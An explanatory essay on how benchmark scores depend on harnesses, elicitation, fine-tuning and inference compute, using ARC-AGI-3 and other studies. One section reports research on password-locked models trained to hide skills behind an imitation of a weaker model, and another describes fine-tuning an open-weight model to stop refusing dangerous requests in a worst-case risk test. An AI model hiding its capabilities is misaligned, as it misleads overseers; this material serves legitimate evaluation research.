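# Do AI benchmark results predict later capability when tools, compute and incentives change?

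## What a benchmark score records and what a forecast adds

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark results when they launch a model, and forecasters extrapolate from them to estimate what later models will do. Accurate scores are enough to compare today's models, but a forecast also needs assumptions about models, tools and budgets that do not exist yet.

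The short history of one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, illustrates most of these assumptions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, released it in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of its own moves. The Foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them solved completely at first sight. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one "harness" (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with another, on the same day and the same private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

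### The parts of a score

A benchmark score such as 62.7% depends on the model, the software around it, the computation it is allowed to use, the tasks and the scoring rule.

The model is a very large set of numbers that training has fixed. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which is the expensive part. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. Several versions of a model can share one product name. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results for Llama 4 from an internal build that differed from the public one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

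The software around the model is its scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a "harness". It gives the model tools and memory and feeds the result of each step into the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately minimal. It gives every company's model the same interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier part of a conversation that grows too long (compaction).

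In July 2026, OpenAI's investigation of poor results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed why this matters so much. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a scaffold that discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn, and eventually it could no longer see its early moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of a word). OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but scores also rose in ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra, and by more points.

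Some scaffolds add more than memory. Before the launch, researchers built scaffolds around three of the public games, and the Foundation then tried these on the whole public set. With the scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. Neither game was among the original three, so the scaffold did help beyond the games it was built around, but very unevenly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series, would exclude any scaffold made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that every customer can switch on. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, scaffolds, more computation or fine-tuning, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a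 measured score and the score that better elicitation would produce.

Then there is inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
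| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points under the Standard harness, but by only about three under the adapter. Oddly, under the Standard harness the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The effect of more reasoning therefore depends on what the scaffold lets the model keep. Budgets also vary between models. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000 and counts a single run without averaging, yet every Astra run in the table cost more, from about $17,000 to almost $50,000.

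An ARC-AGI-3 score can depend on which set of games is used. The benchmark has 25 public games and two private sets of 55, and official scores come from the private set called "semi-private". The paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but the testing policy now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper, though one model is weak evidence. News reports put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by comparing OpenAI's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores came from different games and different scaffolds.

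Finally, a score depends on the scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency. If a good human player needs *h* moves to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for play that beats the human baseline. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. A model that needs 100 moves where the human needed 10 gets 1% for that level. A model that finished every level of every game in twice the human number of moves would score 25%, whereas a plain count of finished games would give it 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so 100% does not represent ordinary human performance.

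Squaring also distorts the trend a forecaster sees. A model that cuts its moves from four times the human number to twice the human number gains about 19 points, and halving them again adds another 75, so steady progress would look like a sudden leap. But this may explain little of the rise in 2026, because ARC Prize found that frontier models mostly either fail to grasp a game or, once they grasp it, play at about human efficiency.

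### Two questions about the future

A benchmark result is a snapshot of one model, under one set-up, at one time. A forecast concerns the trajectory of capability over time, and people often confuse two questions about it. "What will it be able to do in a year?" may refer to the same model, after its users have found better ways to run it, or to the frontier, the best performance any model has reached by then.

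ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen both without a change of model and with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose within three weeks of its first official score, with no change to the model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%, cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. Under ARC Prize's own minimal set-up, the highest score by any model rose from 0.50% in March to 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, and to 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it had reached 81.2% by December, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The paper also gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% under the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter. ARC Prize's own list confirms the 100% but not the 81.2% or the 70.3%.

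Scores from different harnesses are easy to mix up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single ARC-AGI-3 column, without noting that the harness also changed. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison. Changing the model while keeping the Standard harness accounts for 55 of the 92 points, and then changing the harness adds the other 37. The split would probably be different if the harness were changed first, because the two interact. Even the Standard scores were not all produced with the same prompt. ARC Prize's posts under the heading *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explain that it reworded the prompt for the Claude Opus 4.8 test to invite models to carry notes forward, and did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost an estimated $40,000.

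The two paths also influence each other. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper expects later models to incorporate the best general ideas from scaffolds, and it cites step-by-step reasoning as a precedent. Outside researchers first used prompts to get models to write out their reasoning, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do so.

Forecasters mostly try to predict progress at the frontier. If they predict it will be too slow, the governments and firms that listen to them prepare late; if they predict it will be too fast, money goes to the wrong preparations and fewer people heed the next warning. It can also be hard to tell whether a forecast was wrong. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, the commentator Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, if the line on the chart continued, models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, meaning that scores would be too close to the maximum to separate good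 models from better ones. This took less than two months with the provider's adapter, but under the Standard harness the best score in Faisal's December report still had almost 19 points to go. The forecast did not specify a test setup, so whether it came true depends on which one is used.

A regulator needs to forecast both what people will get out of an existing model and how capable future models will be. It needs the first forecast to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. If it treats a low score as the model's limit, it may approve a model that a better scaffold makes dangerous, and the developer cannot recall weights it has published. If it assumes too much later improvement, it delays a useful product unnecessarily. Rules for future models depend on how capable the best models become, and a threshold based on a bad forecast will cover too many models or too few. Developers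 face the same two errors when they choose safeguards for a release. They also face a commercial risk, since a company can spend a year building tools around a weakness that the next model does not have.

A buyer needs to know what a model will do in their own software, and at what price. TNW points out that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. The adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, so a buyer who knows about this gap can close it with some engineering. Astra's best standard run cost about $475 a game and its best adapter run about $340, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester's attempt, plus a $5 bonus for success. A buyer who signs a long contract today is also betting on how soon a better or cheaper model will appear.

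### The argument from snapshot to trajectory

It takes at least five premises to conclude from a score, or a series of scores, that AI will be able to do a certain kind of work by a certain date.

1. The score reflects the model's ability and not mainly the test set-up. If another reasonable scaffold or budget would have moved the result by more than the distance between rival models, then the forecast starts from an uncertain point.

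2. Test conditions will stay fixed, or will change at the rate at which they changed in the past. A trend line already contains years of better scaffolds and larger budgets, because evaluators tested each model with the methods of its day. To extend the line is to assume that these will go on improving at about the same pace.

3. The causes of progress will continue. On the *ARC-AGI-3* paper's account, years of larger training runs did little for scores on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, and the rise came only with models that reason at length before they answer. Extrapolation assumes that the present causes will not run out and that no new one of that size will arrive.

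4. The benchmark keeps its meaning when developers aim at it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and on a private set of puzzle games the model improved on its predecessor far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

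5. Ability on the benchmark carries over to the work of interest. ARC Prize itself notes that its games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, whereas in real workplaces, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes, tasks involve other people and goals change along the way. Scores need not even carry over to other benchmarks: TNW reports that Astra, for all its gains on ARC-AGI-3, only equalled its predecessor on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

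A forecast about the same model does not need the premise about the causes of progress, because it involves no successor, but it depends even more on the premises about test conditions. A forecast about the frontier needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three.

That calculation is too strict in one way, because a premise can be partly true, and a small failure shifts a forecast without ruining it. A poor test set-up makes the starting score too low, which tends to make the forecast too low. If developers target the test, or if test performance carries over poorly to real work, the forecast is too high. These opposite errors can cancel out, so a forecast can be right even when several of its premises are wrong.

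## How much more the same model can do with better tools and further training

A model can fail a benchmark task because it lacks the ability or because the test did not bring the ability out. Better prompts and tools can fix a poor test within weeks, but a missing ability usually has to wait for more training, so a forecaster needs to know which caused a low score. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to bring out ability besides prompts, tools and scaffolds, such as choosing the best of several attempts or having copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning can also bring out an existing ability, but it can teach the model a new one too, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

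### What a model "can" do

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it under some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself supply what is missing. For translating single French words, an instruction to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French-English dictionary is not. Finding a reasonable prompt that works shows that the model possesses the capability. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because such a prompt may be hard to find. Every measured elicitation gap is therefore a lower bound.

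This definition deliberately leaves out fine-tuning. It covers what someone could get from a model through its ordinary interface, but someone who holds the weights can go further. To find out how much further, Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills in models of about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also recovered hidden performance on other kinds, including some hidden behind different passwords.

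One worked program contains almost no information about thousands of other programming problems, so if a model can solve those problems after seeing it, the skill must have come from earlier training. The experiment is limited because the researchers had put the skill in the model and knew what to look for. Recovery of the skill was also worse when the demonstrations were often wrong or when the model could not imitate them well, however many it saw.

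Heavy fine-tuning is different because it may teach a model new skills. In 2022, researchers made Minerva by training Google's language model PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of carefully cleaned scientific papers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this used about a tenth as much compute as PaLM's original training. That much text can contain a good deal of mathematics, so Minerva probably learned some of its abilities from it. A rough test of whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill is how much of that skill the new training data could have supplied.

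*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to produce behaviour it could already reach from training that extends what it can reach. The type of training alone does not establish which has happened. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, and reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it already did.

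A further test, then, is to let the original model try the task many times and see whether it ever finds a correct solution. The number of tries needs a limit, because a model that guesses at random will eventually get any multiple-choice question right. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) extrapolated how an OpenAI model's success rate on professional-level hacking competition problems rises with more tries, and estimated that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of them. That many tries are possible for someone who loses nothing by failing and can recognise a success, but not for someone whose first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

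Tools raise the same difficulty, because when a model uses a calculator, the calculator does the arithmetic. Someone studying the model itself may want to leave the calculator out, as with the French dictionary, but a forecaster who wants to know what people will achieve should count it, because people have calculators.

It seems best to state a budget instead of trying to draw a sharp boundary. For forecasting, a model can do a task if someone with a stated amount of money, data, time and access could get it to do so. The elicitation gap then also depends on the budget, and will be smaller for a customer with a free afternoon than for a laboratory with the model's weights and a million dollars. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, points out that without such details, a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration.

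### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may represent much more progress than ten points on another, which makes it hard to compare a better prompt with, say, a web browser. Davidson and colleagues, who call all such improvements post-training enhancements, therefore expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model with training compute *C* and measure its score *p* without the enhancement.
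2. Measure its score *p*\* with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

The definition assumes that developers always use training compute as efficiently as possible. Step three is difficult because nobody is likely to train a larger model just to find out. One solution is to assume that the score rises by a fixed number of points, *s*, each time training compute grows tenfold. An enhancement that adds *d* points then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(*d*/*s*). If the score rises 10 points per tenfold increase and a scaffold adds 8 points, the scaffold is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^0.8, or about 6.3.

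The compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the slope, meaning how many points the benchmark score rises for each tenfold increase in training compute. The same 8-point improvement is equivalent to 2.5 times the compute if the slope is 20 points, and about 40 times if it is 5. As the slope approaches zero, the figure grows without limit, even though the scaffold still adds only 8 points. A very high compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean only that more training hardly helps on that benchmark.

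Two of Davidson and colleagues' estimates illustrate the problem. The first concerns a "verifier", a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions to a maths problem. Training it with feedback on every step of the reasoning, rather than only on the final answer, raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher than a smaller one, so they estimated that the extra feedback was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. That seems reasonable, though the slope comes from only two models. In the second case, a search-based agent beat a simpler scaffold by 39 points on a question-answering benchmark, where GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points with perhaps ten times the compute. The same method gives a multiple of 10^(39/15), or about 400. This extends a line through two models far beyond the second one,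 and they call the result very uncertain.

Minerva is the extreme case. When it could also generate many answers and submit the most common one, the straight-line method gave gains of about 6 on a benchmark of school maths problems and 1.2 million on one of competition problems. Davidson and colleagues themselves found some of these figures implausible.

A cautious way to measure an enhancement is to compare a small model that has it with a large model that doesn't. If the small model scores higher, the enhancement is worth at least as much as the large model's extra training compute. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so on those questions tool use was worth more than a 20-fold increase in compute.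 On translation, Toolformer showed no significant gain, even though one of its tools was a translation system.

Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance more than using 5 times the training compute would have, and some improved it more than 20 times the compute would have. Fine-tuning for them usually cost less than 1% of the original training, though some made the model about 100 times more expensive to run. UK AISI's description of the gains as "between five and twenty times" seems to imply an upper limit, but many of the survey's figures are lower bounds.

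These figures may also be too high. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and people who propose an enhancement tend to test it where it does well. The estimates for step-by-step reasoning came from comparing PaLM models of different sizes, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, and the gains were smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models. They also suspected that combining several enhancements gives much less than the product of their separate gains. There is no meaningful figure for many agents, because a model without tools cannot run code or browse the web, however much training it has had.

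The survey covers methods from 2023 and earlier, and is good evidence that models of that time could do much more after cheap improvements. It doesn't show how much a 2026 model could still improve, since the developer has probably applied successors to many of those methods before release.

### An early experiment with agents

In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, published an experiment that measured the effects of a developer's training and an outside scaffold separately. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as building a simple web server, repairing a faulty one, or finding an answer online. With the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, while the further-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then tried to improve the scaffold by adding tools, reworking the prompts, and training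 a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score from 30% to 38%, an increase too small to rule out chance.

METR compared the 25-point gain from OpenAI's further training with the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If so, OpenAI's further training had about the same effect as using 10 times the training compute, and METR's scaffolding about the same effect as using 2 times. This very crude calculation puts the effect of outside scaffolding well below most of the figures in the 2023 survey.

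Both scores may be too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompts might have raised its 5%. METR also had no direct access to the weights and left obvious methods untried, so someone else might have scored above 38%. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's 2024 work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version. The March experiment does not support a claim that strong, because its largest elicitation effect was only comparable to a change of model, and the developer produced that effect.

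Two popular open-source scaffolds of the time did worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so adding more software around a model can lower its score.

### Scaffolds for recent models

The effect of scaffolds on newer models ranges from nothing measurable to tens of points. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, gives results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Automatic tests check whether the model's changes to the code work. Switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* puts the scores on Epoch AI's chart at about 55% to 72% across three scaffolds. With 500 problems, the standard error of a difference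 between two such scores is about three points, so these gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch AI believes that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, which may be true, but these two models are too few to show it.

An evaluator's scaffold also changes over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which documents its test method, reports that Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, then re-evaluated the most important models and found that their scores improved significantly. Epoch AI is right to hide the older results by default, because anyone who compared them with the new ones would mistake the upgrade for progress in the models.

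Some reported differences are larger still. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. It also cites a leaderboard on which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by nearly 48 points. A gap that large most likely means that one of the set-ups was not working properly. Such faults are common. The Decoder reports that the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a set of science questions through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. Epoch AI traced such differences to causes like truncated answers and refused connections. Fixing a fault raises the score and counts towards the elicitation gap, but it would be odd to call the recovered points a hidden ability.

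Scores differ less between scaffolds when all of them work well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compares Anthropic's own result for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, with 77.6% under OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, and 76.8% under mini-SWE-agent, a minimal one. Google's own figure for Gemini 3 Pro was only two points higher than the open-source one. Changing the model had a much larger effect. Under mini-SWE-agent, Opus 4.5 scored 24 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

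METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether a model's time horizon is longer when the model runs in its developer's own scaffold. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR normally uses two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again in a loop. Triframe adds an adviser and has copies of the model propose and rate possible actions before each step. Sceptics suspected that these scaffolds understated models' time horizons, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex respectively. METR therefore ran Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex on the same tasks.

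Neither Claude Code nor Codex helped. METR resampled its results at random many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what one would expect from two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may be slightly worse. METR worried that it had given Claude Code too few tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

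The transcripts suggest one reason. Developers build these products for use with a person who checks in on the work, and METR's tasks have no such person. GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wished, although there was no user. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used most of them in a script that did not print the answers. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two products were rough, and that better prompting might help them moderately.

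Claude Code added 9.5 points to Opus 4.5's score in one comparison and nothing in another. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baseline scaffolds. The gain from a new scaffold depends as much on the old scaffold as on the new one, so a claim like "scaffolding adds ten points" means little without the baseline.

Small samples also make the effect of scaffolds hard to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. The largest difference between scaffolds for one model was 27 points, for GPT-4o. That is only four tasks, and chance variation in a single trial was about half as large. Any figure for the "largest" effect of a scaffold is also biased upward, because the best of four uncertain scores will nearly always be somewhat higher than the worst, even when all four scaffolds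 are equally good.

Still, some of the large effects on recent models are real. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes a controlled comparison on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, with the hypotheses fixed in advance. Across three scaffolds and five models, changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points, according to *Mingbird* (2026), a paper on scaffolds for small models. In investment banking tasks, by contrast, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the choice among three open-source scaffolds had only a modest effect on the quality of work from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though it had a substantial effect on how long the work took. No scaffold was clearly best for both models.

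Averages can also hide some of the gap. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. Suppose a model solves half the tasks with one scaffold and the other half with another. A user who tries both, and can recognise a correct result, would get every task done, but a benchmark that reports the better of the two scores would show only 50%.

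### Fine-tuning open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what the most capable of them could achieve this way. For this test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with skilled engineers and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

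In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. On one test, the released model had scored zero because it declined to answer, so the elicitation gap there was unrelated to the test's difficulty. Some of the rise came from real improvement, including better use of a web browser. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness.

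In cybersecurity the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The team also tried imitation of a stronger model's solutions, a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps, and repeated attempts, but none of these added more than four points. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model had never refused these tasks and that the browser rarely helped. Most of its failures came from general problems such as bad time management and giving up too early, which its earlier training had already addressed.

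In both fields, the fine-tuned model generally performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model already available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a significant increase in the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so a reader may reasonably discount a result that permitted the release. But few outsiders could have trained the model as well as OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, and that others had obtained gains from more elaborate ones. They tested the worst case under the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when methods improve.

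### The overhang argument

Some AI safety researchers believe that released models contain a large amount of unused ability, which they call an overhang. They argue that companies hurry on to the next model before properly studying the last one. It took users years to discover much of what GPT-3 could do, and there is no reason to suppose they now find everything in a few weeks. Improvements after training are cheap, so many people can look for them. If this is right, a model may have passed a danger threshold while its test scores are still well below it. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety margin for this reason.

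The usual reply is that developers now do this work themselves. In 2023, models had little training in using tools, and outsiders had to write programs, called scaffolds, that prompted them to plan, check their work and keep track of what they had done. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach models these habits, so a model trained this way would make a plan even without an outside scaffold prompting it to.

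For coding and similar work, recent evidence suggests that better tools and further training add little to what a model can already do with a basic setup. METR found no gain from using Claude Code and Codex, a minimal scaffold came within about four points of Anthropic's own result for Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's best methods hardly improved gpt-oss in cybersecurity. Epoch AI and others report larger gaps between scaffolds. Those gaps show that a poor scaffold can lower a model's score by many points, but not that choosing a good one reveals a previously unknown ability.

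Training in tool use may have made the choice of scaffold more important in one respect. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that commercial models did best in their own developers' scaffolds. Two open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and Minimax-M2, improved by 10.6% and 8.6% in Anthropic's scaffold, possibly because their developers had trained them for it. The comparison used only ten scenarios, so the evidence is only suggestive. But if training fits a model to a particular set-up, an evaluator who uses a different one will underestimate what the model can do. A similar effect may explain why GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's adapter than with the Standard harness.

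The reply is weaker for work that developers do not train for. Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success, which software tests provide but many office jobs do not. Better elicitation might still reveal substantial ability at such work, and the 28-point differences on GAIA give some support to this. Refusals are another exception, because a model that declines to answer has a large elicitation gap that anyone with the weights can close.

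Scaffold comparisons cannot rule out one version of the overhang argument, because they test only the methods that exist now. The largest gains have come from new kinds of training that outsiders could not have tried beforehand, such as the step from prompted reasoning to o1. To find out how large the remaining overhang usually is, researchers would have to apply today's best methods to an open-weight model from several years ago, with a fixed limit on cost. The result would show how much evaluators missed at the time.

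If developers do tend to build into models what scaffolds once supplied, a carefully elicited score can help forecast the next model's capability. UK AISI thinks elicitation experiments could be a cheap guide to later capability, and at least one example is encouraging. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* quotes figures from an earlier paper that made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Opus 4.5 later beat both scores with a minimal scaffold, reaching 76.8%.

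## How scores change with the compute spent on a task

Evaluators limit how much computation a model may use on a task, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens. A model that reaches the limit without an answer fails the task, even if it was close to a solution. In that case, the same model may succeed with a higher limit.

### One point on a curve

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task. Two succeed within one million tokens, two more succeed between one million and ten million, and six never succeed. The model scores 20% with a limit of one million tokens and 40% with a limit of ten million. Any published score is one point on a curve of score against token limit. If the curve is still rising at the limit used, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do with the same scaffold. If the curve has flattened, more tokens will probably add little, although a different scaffold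 might raise the score.

METR (2026) describes two ways to reduce a curve of score against spending to one number. An evaluator can report the score at which the curve levels off, if it does, or can choose a target score and report the lowest spending that reaches it, if the model ever reaches it.

Readers often cannot tell how much compute was used to get a published score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 papers, model reports and leaderboards for the benchmarks they studied in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, and found that 42 gave no token budget.

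### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured these curves for six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (coding problems), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a second model marks against doctors' criteria). They also reused AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks: a set of 71 short puzzles known as capture-the-flag tasks, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Together, the results cover 12 models, though no single benchmark covers them all.

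Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task under each condition. The team gave the models more room in three ways:

- They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. The hacking benchmarks allowed up to 50 and 100 million.
- Compaction condensed the earlier part of the running record once it passed 130,000 tokens.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers. The attempt ended early if it kept submitting what another model judged to be the same answer.

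In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct or, for HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain relative to a typical published budget, combining both conditions, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Budget tested, tokens | Gain, points |
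|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains have spreads almost as large as the gains, so an average gain of 12 points poorly predicts the gain for any one model. The rows are also hard to compare because the budget grew tenfold on FrontierMath, nearly eightyfold on Humanity's Last Exam and less than twofold on SWE-Bench Pro. If scores rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in budget, that amount is about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on TerminalBench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench.

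By this rough conversion, TerminalBench is among the benchmarks where the budget greatly affects scores, and all six models were still improving on it at ten million tokens. The typical budget in the table is generous, because it corresponds to the longest time limit on any TerminalBench task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, starts from a lower budget and finds a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between one million and ten million tokens, but doesn't make clear whether that means percentage points.

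How an attempt ended helps to distinguish a run that stopped too early from a real failure. With feedback, 39% of the unsuccessful attempts on TerminalBench used the whole budget. On SWE-Bench Pro only about 1% did, and the rest ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens might help some of the TerminalBench attempts succeed, but they are unlikely to help when the model keeps repeating a wrong answer.

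Models sometimes score higher when they split a budget across several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only three to six points on the other three benchmarks. HealthBench scores therefore rise sharply with more attempts, although they hardly rise with longer ones. Some of that 28-point gain is probably luck, because the marking was noisy and the best of ten marks is more likely to be one that the marker set too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average but doesn't remove this bias.

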